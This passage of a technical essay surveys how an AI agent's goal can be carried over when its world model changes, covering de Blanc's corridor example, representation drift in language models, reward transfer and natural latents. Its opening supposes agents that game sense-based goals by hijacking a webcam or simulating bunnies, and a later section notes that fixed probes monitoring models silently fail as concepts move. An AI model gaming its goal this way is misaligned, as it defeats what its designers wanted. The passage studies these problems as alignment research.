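One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal over sense data, an option de Blanc rejected. AIXI could then pursue the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds without any concept of diamond. But the easiest way to see many such pictures is to build a machine that takes over the webcam and plays them.

Herd and colleagues described a similar risk for an agent that values cute, fluffy bunnies. Real bunnies need food and somewhere to live, so the agent might simulate some instead and feed the result to its own senses. The more capable an agent is, the more easily it can do this.

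The other way to avoid the problem is to freeze the ontology. De Blanc objected that an agent with a fixed ontology isn't very powerful. AIXI-atomic can predict quantum experiments only because it has unlimited computing power. A real agent that could only model the world as classical atoms would have to discover quantum chemistry by imagining a computer that simulates it, and would probably never succeed.

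A milder version freezes only the terms of the goal. The agent may build any model it likes, but it must assign value using its original concepts, so it needs a map that translates the new model's forecasts into those concepts. It may adopt a new definition only when the old and new definitions give the same answers to questions of value, and this test covers only the cases that the old concepts can describe.

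Herd and colleagues saw a conflict between preventing motivation drift and preventing representation drift. If designers hard-code a goal so that the agent's preferences can't change, the agent will keep learning and may come to interpret the goal differently. To prevent that, the designers would have to specify everything by hand rather than let the agent use its intelligence to interpret the goal. For a goal such as human happiness, Herd and colleagues thought this impossible, or at best impractically slow.

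### Representation drift in trained systems

Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, already provide some evidence for Yudkowsky's point that a more efficient representation can make a goal's terms stop fitting long before new physics does. Researchers can compare copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) provides the best evidence. It examines how models with about a billion parameters learn to match verbs to their subjects, by looking for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that respond to something recognisable in the text. In one model, Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% after training on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy then stayed level until 286 billion tokens, but the features that produced it kept changing.

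Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, and expressed each feature's contributions as shares that add up to 1. A feature that detected the letters "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15. A feature that detected prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. In a multilingual model, features that worked in several languages replaced features that worked in one.

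A goal attached to the "-ans" feature early in training would have depended on a feature that later lost much of its role, with no visible change in the model's accuracy. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation, but the study concerned grammar in fairly small models, and people labelled the features by hand. It didn't test whether a goal would have adapted as the features changed.

It also matters whether a concept has disappeared or only moved. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by treating a concept as a direction in the network's activity, which a later part of the network, the reader, picks up. If the concept and the reader both point along (1, 0), the reader receives a signal of 1. If training rotates the concept by 60 degrees, the signal falls to 0.5, and at 90 degrees it falls to 0. The concept is still as strong as before, so rotating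 the reader to match would restore the full signal. If the concept has faded away, no reader can recover it.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a clear case of a concept that had moved. Probes, simple models that researchers fit to a network's activity to read concepts from it, fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps of training. Dingeto then ran the old and new versions of the network on the same inputs and fitted a map between their activities. The map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, so the information was all still there. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the change was more complicated than a relabelling.

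Refitting doesn't always recover everything. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for writing code. The score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore avoided about half of the loss. The rest may come from information that the model no longer holds or that a simple probe can't read.

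Other concepts hardly move. In *Capsule Lens* (2026), the directions for everyday words such as "breakfast" and "police" turned by about 11 to 15 degrees at one layer during 200 steps of reinforcement learning. A readout aligned with the original direction would still pick up about 97% of the signal. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined information about a text's authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Probe results on the text itself changed little, but the model used the information differently when it formed an answer. A concept can therefore stay in place while its connection to behaviour changes.

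A direction can even change its apparent meaning without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction that separated true answers from false ones in Google's Gemma 3. To make sure that it didn't just track the answer the model was about to give, they included examples in which the user announced that it was opposite day. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. True and false answers to basic science questions mostly stayed on their original sides, but for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" they switched.

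Lampinen and colleagues suggested that the model may have been playing a role the conversation called for. If so, the direction may never have represented truth in general, and the model's concept of truth need not have changed. A goal that rewarded activity along that direction would have gone wrong whether or not the concept changed.

Most of these results concern probes that researchers added from outside. The parts of a network that read its concepts are trained along with those concepts, and Masip and colleagues showed in a simplified model that training pulls the two towards each other. A learned goal might therefore adapt to changes that would make a fixed probe fail. In the same model, a concept is safest when the new task doesn't use it, and most at risk when the new task uses it in a conflicting way.

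A goal kept outside the network, such as a reward that depends on a fixed probe, has no such help. The probe keeps returning numbers after the concept has moved, much as U keeps counting classical atoms. Dingeto concluded that anyone using probes to monitor a model during training has to recalibrate them as the model changes.

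## Building a map from the new ontology to the old one

Once someone notices that a goal's terms no longer fit, they need a map φ from the new states to the old ones to translate the goal. De Blanc's 2011 paper gives a procedure that computes φ from the two models alone, with no input about what matters. The procedure gives a sensible answer for the one goal the paper translates, but odder answers for other goals in the same example, for reasons we can trace.

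### Two models that simulate each other

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor signal that depends on the resulting state. Chance can affect both the move and the signal.

A few matrices describe such a model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, in which each column lists the probabilities of the next states given one current state. An observation matrix A has a column for each state that lists the probabilities of the sensor signals. The old model consists of T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one of T₁ˣ and A₁.

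φ is a matrix too. Each of its columns stands for a new state and lists the probabilities with which it counts as each old state. If we write the old utilities as a row U, the new ones are the product Uφ, known as the composition of U with φ. For example, if clean is worth 1 and dirty is worth 0, a new state that counts as clean with probability 0.7 and as dirty with probability 0.3 gets a utility of 0.7.

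De Blanc wanted φ to depend on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly isomorphic, it should nearly do so. De Blanc expects some resemblance between the models because both describe the same reality.

To make this precise, de Blanc used an idea from computer science called bisimulation, in which each of two systems can simulate the other. This takes a second map, from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. We can then predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the current state into old terms with φ, applying the action in the old model, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. The maps are good if this prediction agrees with the new model's own, and if the same procedure in the opposite direction agrees with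 the old model's. The two models should also predict similar sensor signals for states that the maps match.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a forecast Q is from the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is zero if the two are the same. If only one outcome is possible and Q gave it probability q, the divergence is −ln q. A forecast of 0.9 then costs 0.11, a forecast of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a forecast of zero costs infinitely much. For two matrices, the method adds up the divergences of their columns. It then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

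Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The last two terms follow de Blanc's verbal description. The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each term, and matrices of those sizes can't be multiplied.

U doesn't appear in this formula, so the same φ translates every goal. De Blanc imagined a programmer writing a utility function for one model and translating it automatically to a family of other models before switching the agent on.

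### The corridor

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk through an end wall, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, though a better one may exist elsewhere. The best φ from ten runs was as follows.

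| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities are (0, 0, 0, 1), so the new ones are the bottom row of the matrix, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The paper stops there, but we can use the matrix to translate other goals.

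| Goal | Old utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Stand in the second cell | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0) |
| Get as far right as possible | (0, 1, 2, 3) | (0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3) |

The map preserves the right end because the agent has a sensor signal for it. The inner cells all look the same, so the agent can only identify them by counting steps from an end. The old second cell was second from the left and third from the right, but in the new corridor those positions are cells 2 and 3, respectively. The old goal doesn't specify which end to count from, and φ gives one of these cells full value and the other about half.

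Cell 3's value of 0.503 makes no difference if the agent can walk to cell 2. But suppose the agent must choose between staying in cell 3 and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of ending up in cell 2 and a 40% chance of ending up in a worthless cell. It will gamble, though it would stay if cell 3 were worth 0.7.

To see where the half comes from, let p be the probability with which cell 3 counts as the old second cell, so that 1 − p is the probability with which it counts as the old third cell. When the agent steps right from cell 3, it arrives in cell 4. The detour through the old model can get this right only if cell 3 counted as the old second cell, because otherwise the step leads to the right end. When the agent steps left, the detour can be right only if cell 3 counted as the old third cell. Apart from a constant, these two steps therefore cost

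−ln p − ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = ½. At p = 0.9 it rises from 1.39 to 2.41. The fit is not very good even at the best value. With the published maps, the detour for a step right gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36, and it gives the right end about 0.5.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, a commenter asked why it used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The choice matters a good deal. Suppose we score the maps by total variation distance instead, which is the amount of probability a forecast puts in the wrong place. For simplicity, we match the four old cells one to one with new cells 1, 2, 4 and 5, and leave only cell 3 undecided. The step right from cell 3 then has an error of 1 − p and the step left has an error of p. These add up to 1 whatever p is, and the other errors that involve p cancel in the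 same way. Every split therefore fits equally well, and the second-cell goal could give cell 3 any value from 0 to 1.

So the half comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence's heavy penalty for confident mistakes. That penalty makes sense for measuring forecasts, but it has nothing to do with how much an agent should want to stand in cell 3. Another commenter in the discussion thought it premature to look for specific algorithms when changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical problems. The corridor example suggests that an algorithm can settle such a problem without its user realising there was one.

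### Ties that prediction can't break

In the corridor, the fit at least gave some basis for mapping cell 3. In other cases, opposite maps fit equally well. Suppose an agent values real diamonds and not counterfeits, and both its old and its new model have one state for owning a real stone and one for owning a fake. The two stones behave the same way and look the same to the agent's sensors. A map that matches real with real and fake with fake has a perfect score, and so does a map that swaps them. The first gives the real diamond a utility of 1 and the fake 0, and the second does the reverse. Hill-climbing would reach one or the other, depending on where it started. If the agent noticed the tie and averaged the two maps, each stone would get 0.5, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a real diamond.

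Better instruments can break some ties of this kind. Jewellers' testers measure how well a stone conducts heat, so an agent with one could tell diamond from glass. But people also care about differences that may not show up in any measurement, such as whether a ring is the one their grandmother wore or a perfect replica.

In *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries*, Borgqvist, Browning and colleagues (2026) studied models, like those biologists use for blood sugar or the spread of tuberculosis, in which hidden quantities change over time and we see only some outputs. A symmetry of such a model is a smooth change to its hidden quantities and constants that leaves every output the same at every moment. They proved that the combinations of hidden quantities and constants we can recover from the outputs, at least locally, are exactly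 those that no symmetry changes.

For example, suppose a drug breaks down at a constant rate and a meter shows k times the amount x in the blood, where k is unknown. If we double k and halve x, the readings stay the same forever. The readings determine kx but not x, so the evidence is enough to define a goal of keeping kx above some level, but not a goal about x. The theorem covers differential equations and not maps between ontologies, but the same reasoning applies to the diamonds. Swapping the two states doesn't affect the goal of owning a stone that looks like a diamond, because both states have a utility of 1. The swap does change the goal of owning a real diamond, however accurate the agent's predictions are. An agent could check for this problem by listing the swaps that don't affect its predictions and asking for help if any of them would change its goal.

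A robotics experiment produced a tie of this sort. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for one simulated agent to learn from another with a different body. The method compares only distances within each agent's behaviour, matching situations that are far apart for one agent with situations that are far apart for the other, so the agents need no shared sensors or actions. In one test, a two-legged walker learned from a single demonstration by a running cheetah. Depending on the random seed, it learned to move either forward or backward. Both directions have the right pattern of distances, but only moving forward counts as success.

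Fickinger and colleagues pointed out that running the method with different seeds can find the good solution, if somebody can recognise it. De Blanc's agent avoids this mistake because "left" and "right" keep their labels when the model changes. Assuming that sensors and actions stay fixed limits where De Blanc's method applies, but it also provides some of the information the method needs.

### Preferences about translations

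The smaller of Colthurst's (2013) two objections to de Blanc's approach was that an agent shouldn't need to construct φ, because the evidence for a new ontology nearly always suggests a mapping too. Special relativity, for instance, limited velocities to the speed of light and also included rules for combining them. This is a good point, and a scientist would surely use such rules rather than hill-climbing. But new physics can suggest more than one mapping, as it does for the temperature of liquid helium.

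The larger objection was to composition itself. Suppose an agent thinks it lives on a line with positions 0 to 9 and wants to get to the high end, so U(x) = x. Then it learns that the positions actually run from 0 to 99. If φ divides the new position by ten and drops the remainder, the new utility function is a staircase on which every position from 90 to 99 is worth 9, so the agent will stop at 90. Colthurst compared this to aliasing, the jagged edges that appear when a computer draws a smooth line with too few pixels, and suggested that the agent really wants something like x/10.

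A commenter replied that de Blanc's φ is probabilistic and so can change gradually. The corridor example supports this, since the goal of getting as far right as possible becomes (0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3), which rises at every step. The rise is uneven, though, with the first and last steps adding 1 each and the two middle steps adding about half as much. An even rise would have given (0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3).

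Colthurst proposed starting with a prior, which assigns each possible utility function a plausibility before we look at the old goal. The prior expresses what Colthurst called meta-preferences, such as a preference for smooth, symmetric or simple functions. The agent then picks the most plausible function that agrees with the old goal on average. For every old state, the new states that map to it must have an average utility equal to the old state's utility. (Strictly, x/10 fails this condition by a constant 0.45, but subtracting the constant doesn't change any choice.)

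These preferences favor some readings of the old goal over others. If the goal was to get as far along the line as possible, smoothing gives the right answer. If the goal awarded points for reaching each of ten rooms, then positions 90 to 99 are all in the last room and the staircase was right. The old function had only one number for that stretch of the line, which is consistent with both goals. Colthurst accepted this and said that whoever designs the agent has to supply good meta-preferences along with a good goal. In one example, an agent that avoids risks with some resource discovers a second resource, and its old goal doesn't determine whether it should avoid risks with that one too.

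We could also judge a translation by the decisions it leads to, and require that the agent's best option, described in old terms, is still the best one under the old goal. This rules out gross errors. But in the corridor, cell 2 is still the best place to be whether cell 3 is worth 0, 0.5 or 0.9, so the second-cell goal passes with any of these values and the test doesn't help with the gamble.

### Bisimulation with rewards

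In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. Researchers in the field have long used bisimulation to shrink models by merging states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Merging such states loses nothing that matters for the task.

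This version includes rewards, which de Blanc's formula leaves out, so it would never merge a real diamond with a counterfeit that is worth less. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to a distance between states in two different models:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ · W(s, s′, a) }.

R₁ and R₂ are the two reward functions, γ is the discount factor, and W compares the two models' forecasts of the next state. W is the minimum average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one forecast into the other. The distance d is therefore defined in terms of itself, but Tao and colleagues proved that the distances converge if we start with all of them at zero and apply the formula repeatedly.

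They also proved a limit on how much reward an agent loses if it matches each new state to an old one and does what the best old policy would do there. With γ = 0.9, if each new state is within 0.05 of its matched old state, the agent loses at most 20 × 0.05 = 1 in total reward, out of a possible 10 if rewards run from 0 to 1. The limit held in tests on small random models, while an earlier, unproven measure failed to bound the loss.

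However, we need R₂ to calculate d, and R₂ is what goal transport is supposed to find. If we give each new state the reward of the old state we matched it with, the difference in rewards is zero for every matched pair, no matter how we matched them. For example, if we swap the diamond and the counterfeit, the distance is still zero, but the guarantee of no loss applies to the wrong goal.

The same gap appears in other work that resembles de Blanc's more closely. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines a reward on a small set of abstract states and composes it with a map from the detailed states, just as de Blanc composed U with φ. It proves that an agent trained on the result acts nearly optimally under the original reward, but that reward is already defined on the detailed states. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*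 (2025) gives each abstract state a probability distribution over detailed ones, which is mathematically the same kind of object as φ, but it too starts from a model that has rewards.

These studies aim to make a known problem smaller, so they can reasonably take the rewards as given. But even when every detailed state has a known reward, moving to a coarser ontology requires a choice. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, written in 2021 and posted in 2026) defines the reward of a merged state as a weighted average of the rewards of the states it replaces, without fixing the weights. If a robot's new map merges a clean square worth 1 with a dirty one worth 0, the merged square can have any value in between.

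Sometimes no single weighting is right. In one example, an action taken in a merged state earns a reward of 0 if the agent arrived by one route and 1 if it arrived by another, because the routes lead to different states that the new description no longer separates. Vereecken and colleagues avoid this problem by building their abstractions from predictions of "outcomes", features of the environment that affect reward and that several tasks share. This works when the old and new descriptions share such features.

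### What engineers add to the models

Engineers do move rewards and skills between different representations. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) presents SAPS, a method that estimates a map between the internal representations of two agents that learned in visually different versions of an environment. The map lets the part of one agent that processes images work with the part of the other that chooses actions, with no further training. Estimating it requires anchors, which are pairs of corresponding observations.

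*BIFROST* (2026) also uses paired data, in this case to bring a simulation and the real world into one shared representation. It trains that representation to predict the reward in the real environment. This makes sense for a robot whose real task has a known reward, but it requires having the target reward from the start.

*CrossBFM* (2026) moves rewards between humanoid robots with different bodies. It keeps the reward terms that refer to features all the robots have, such as how upright they are and how high their knees are, and discards the terms about particular joints. To set what counts as a high knee on a shorter robot, it compares where each position falls in that robot's own range of poses. A person might well agree with both choices, but discarding the joint terms would lose a goal that was really about one joint, and using relative heights would lose a goal of reaching a shelf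 at a fixed height.

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward from an expert's behaviour and then trains an agent on it elsewhere. Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward it transfers is defined only after fixing a normalization, a convention that picks one of them. More varied demonstrations help. If a driver brakes before every bend, we can't tell whether the driver dislikes speed or skidding, but watching the same driver on dry and icy roads might tell us. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method that chooses the conditions for the next demonstration, and it needed significantly fewer demonstrations. Their environments differ in how actions lead to results, which is an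 easier case than a change in the terms that describe the states.

All of these methods add something to the two models, whether matched examples, a known reward, a choice of features or an expert to watch. This supports the view that the models alone are not enough, and suggests that the missing information may sometimes be small. One stone labelled as real would break the tie between the diamonds, and one sentence about which end to count from would settle the value of cell 3.

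### Size, search and imperfect matches

The corridor has four states in one model and five in the other. A flat with 100 squares, each clean or dirty, has about 10³² states once we include the robot's position, and φ would need a column for every state of the new model. De Blanc left others to find efficient maps between large, structured ontologies, and to handle models that are continuous or that divide time into steps of a different length.

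Later work has removed some of these restrictions. Tao and colleagues have a version of their distance for models with different sets of actions, and the method of Fickinger and colleagues handles continuous models with different numbers of dimensions. Local optima are a more serious problem. In most engineering problems, a search that gets stuck gives a somewhat worse solution to the same problem, but here it gives the agent a different goal, which the agent will pursue as competently as the right one.

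A near-isomorphism may also not exist. Shokri (2026) argues in *TERRA*, a proposal without experiments, that physically unrelated domains almost never match exactly, and derives a lower limit on the mismatch that any map must leave. If an agent keeps using its old model to forecast in the new domain, the error can grow with every step. If each step adds an error of 0.01 and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the bound after 50 steps is about 11.6, compared with 0.5 if the errors merely add up. Composing U with φ avoids this compounding, because the agent forecasts with the new model and translates only the outcomes. But Shokri's condition for recovering the map from data, that nothing except the domain's symmetries is left undetermined, still allows ties between maps that differ by a symmetry.

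Finally, a capable agent probably wouldn't have a flat list of states for φ to work on. Yudkowsky suggested in *ontology identification* that a realistic agent would have something like a map of the world with several levels, and would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. He knew of no formal account of how to reason with such maps, let alone how to attach a utility function to one that keeps changing. If the agent's goal depends on only a few concepts, it may not need a map between whole models. Some recent work looks for concepts that any sufficiently good new model is guaranteed to contain.

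## Choosing concepts that a new model is sure to contain

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that concepts of a particular kind have counterparts in a new model if the old and new models meet certain conditions.

The theorem is about latents, variables that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Many goals depend on them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a post on the same idea, points out that people care about friends and cool-looking trees, and did so long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

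Two models can make the same predictions with different latents, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In the post's example, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about a long list of numbers. Alice thinks of them as rolls of a biased die, while Bob uses a large neural network in which nothing is labeled "bias". If Alice wants Bob to make the die fairer, she needs to know whether anything in the network corresponds to the bias.

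### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what both agents can observe, such as the first 100 numbers and the next 100. A latent Λ mediates between them if they are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The die's bias does this. If Alice knows the bias exactly, the first 100 rolls don't help her to predict the next 100.

A latent is redundant if we can work it out from either part alone, so that

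Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. The bias is approximately redundant, because 100 rolls give a reasonable estimate of it. A natural latent is one that satisfies both conditions.

Temperature is the standard example. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, two small chunks some distance apart each contain so many atoms that measuring either one gives the temperature very precisely, so temperature is redundant. The atoms also move chaotically, so once we know the temperature, the detailed motion in one chunk is almost no help in predicting the motion in the other. This means temperature mediates between the two chunks.

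A natural latent can stop being one if we add information to it or remove some. The temperature together with the position of one atom in the first chunk still mediates between the chunks, but we can't work out that position from the second chunk. We can easily tell from either chunk whether the gas is warmer than 20 degrees, but that fact doesn't mediate between them, because each chunk still carries further information about the other's temperature.

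### Why the translation exists

Suppose that Alice's and Bob's models give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each agent has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's latent is sure to be a function of any mediating latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural.

A natural latent is enough because each value of Bob's latent leaves only one possible value for Alice's. If some value left two, say a with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.3, there would be a 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 chance that X₁ indicated a while X₂ indicated b, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent. But Alice's latent is redundant, so X₁ and X₂ always indicate the same value.

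For the other direction, suppose that Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use. Bob could simply use X₁. It mediates trivially, because once we know X₁, there is nothing left to learn about it from X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant. The theorem already assumes that it mediates, so it is natural. (Without this assumption, Alice could use a constant, which is a function of everything and useless as a concept.)

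If Alice's utility function U depends only on her latent, she can now carry it over. Let g be the function that turns Bob's latent into hers. The new utility function is then

V(λ) = U(g(λ)),

where λ is a value of Bob's latent. This has the same form as de Blanc's translation, but g covers a single concept, and nobody had to choose it by a measure of fit. The first half of the proof also uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent and the mediation of Bob's. A goal of keeping the gas above 20 degrees therefore carries over too, although its concept isn't a natural latent.

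The theorem guarantees that g exists, but a researcher still has to find the right part of Bob's model. In the die example, they could search the network for patterns of activity that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100. Any such pattern must encode the bias, at least approximately, though it may encode other things too.

### Two batches of coin flips

Concepts rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measured the errors in bits of entropy. If the possible values of a variable have probabilities pᵢ, its entropy is

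H = −Σᵢ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ.

The result of a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and something we already know has an entropy of 0.

In their numerical example, Carol has a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (the side that came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch may have a different majority from the first.

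Wentworth and Lorell calculated that someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Almost all of it comes from coins that are nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The bias falls in that range about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then close to 1 bit.

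The theorem's bound on how uncertain the old concept can be, given the new latent, is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

If Carol knows the bias, her average uncertainty about the first median is about 0.041 bits, which is below the bound of 0.12 bits. If she always guesses the likelier side, she is wrong about 1.3% of the time. The bound alone would allow a much higher error rate, because with 0.12 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no concept, the best guess can be wrong in as many as 6% of cases.

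The bound also depends on how we divide the observations. It gets weaker as the number of parts increases, and smaller parts contain less information. A single roll of a die, for example, gives a very poor estimate of the die's bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommended treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500 instead of 1,000 separate observations.

### When the guarantee applies

The two models must agree about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else. This condition is awkward for a change of ontology, since agents often adopt a new model because the old one made wrong predictions. Classical and quantum physics agree well enough about the air in a living room, so a goal about its temperature should carry over. They disagree about liquid helium, so the theorem doesn't apply to a goal about that, even though this is the goal the agent needs help carrying over.

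The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy but assumes exact agreement about the observations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed that in a related problem, near agreement can guarantee much less than exact agreement. They studied networks, including language models and image classifiers, that represent each input as a list of numbers and compare it with a similar list for each possible output. If two of these networks give exactly the same probabilities, under a mild condition a linear map turns one network's representations into the other's.

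Nielsen and colleagues then constructed pairs of networks whose probabilities were only nearly the same. Over a series of such pairs, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, but the similarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.001. The differences can lie in outcomes to which both networks assign negligible probability. A network that assigns nearly all its probability to "cat" and "dog" for a picture still gives tiny probabilities to "chair" and "spaceship", and these also help determine its representation.

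Both networks in such a pair still group inputs by their most likely label, so a goal about cats could survive even though no linear map connects the representations as a whole. A goal that depends on how similar cats are to chairs would be less likely to survive.

The agents must also divide the observations in the same way. If X₁ and X₂ are readings from thermometers in two corners of a room, the guarantee no longer holds once somebody installs different sensors. The guarantee in the theorem about self-modifying agents also fails when the sensors change.

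Bob's latent must also explain everything the two parts have in common. A latent that tracks only the humidity of the room wouldn't qualify, because the temperatures in the two corners would still be related. X₁ itself mediates, so every model has some latent that qualifies. But using X₁ means storing the raw data and working out the old concept from it each time.

Even if all these conditions hold, a goal may not depend on a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell showed that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be worked out from either part alone and accounts for the whole relationship between the two parts. The number of clean squares in a flat does not qualify, because nobody can work it out from the kitchen alone.

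We may be able to build such goals from simpler pieces. We can tell that a stone is diamond by examining either half of it, so its crystal structure is a plausible natural latent. An agent that can recognise diamond in each stone can then add up the stones. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that most everyday concepts are probably structures made of several latents, and that the work on building these structures is unfinished.

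A designer could also start by choosing a goal that depends only on natural latents. But if the designer wanted something else, replacing it with a more portable concept is already a translation, and the theorem doesn't show whether that translation is good.

### Do trained networks share concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds and networks largely end up with similar concepts by default. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have most of the concept beforehand. For networks, Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

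Most tests of the hypothesis check whether two networks represent the same items as similar. Researchers take 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture and its caption, they list the ten other pictures that a vision network represents as most similar to the picture, and the ten other captions that a language model represents as most similar to the caption. If three of the listed pictures have their captions on the other list, the score is 0.3. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

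Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models resembled vision networks more closely. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suspected that size explained part of this trend. Larger networks have more dimensions, which increase chance similarity on some measures, and more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained. Across 204 pairs of networks, the correlation between capability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between capability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

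They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the overall layout does converge. It compared each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. More capable networks had more links in common, but this trend flattened when the links also had to be similar in length.

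That requirement was strict, since at the middle setting two lengths that differed by 10% received less than a thousandth of the full credit. But some goals do depend on distances. If an agent's goal is to keep a garden within a certain distance of how it looked last year, a new network could preserve every neighbour and still change which gardens fall within that distance.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raised a more serious objection, that 1,024 items are too few. In such a small set, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car, so both networks are likely to choose it. In a larger set, the vision network might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the set to 15 million items, the score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores stayed between 0.35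 and 0.62 for pairs in which both networks used text or both used pictures.

The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, which suggests the networks share broad categories but arrange the items inside them differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found the most capable recent ones no longer followed the original trend.

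Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attributed part of this last result to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to a vision network was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions. Cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered it only to 0.59, so clarity seems to matter more than detail. The neighbour scores reached just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for networks of the same kind. But these tests also used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so they don't answer the objection about fine detail.

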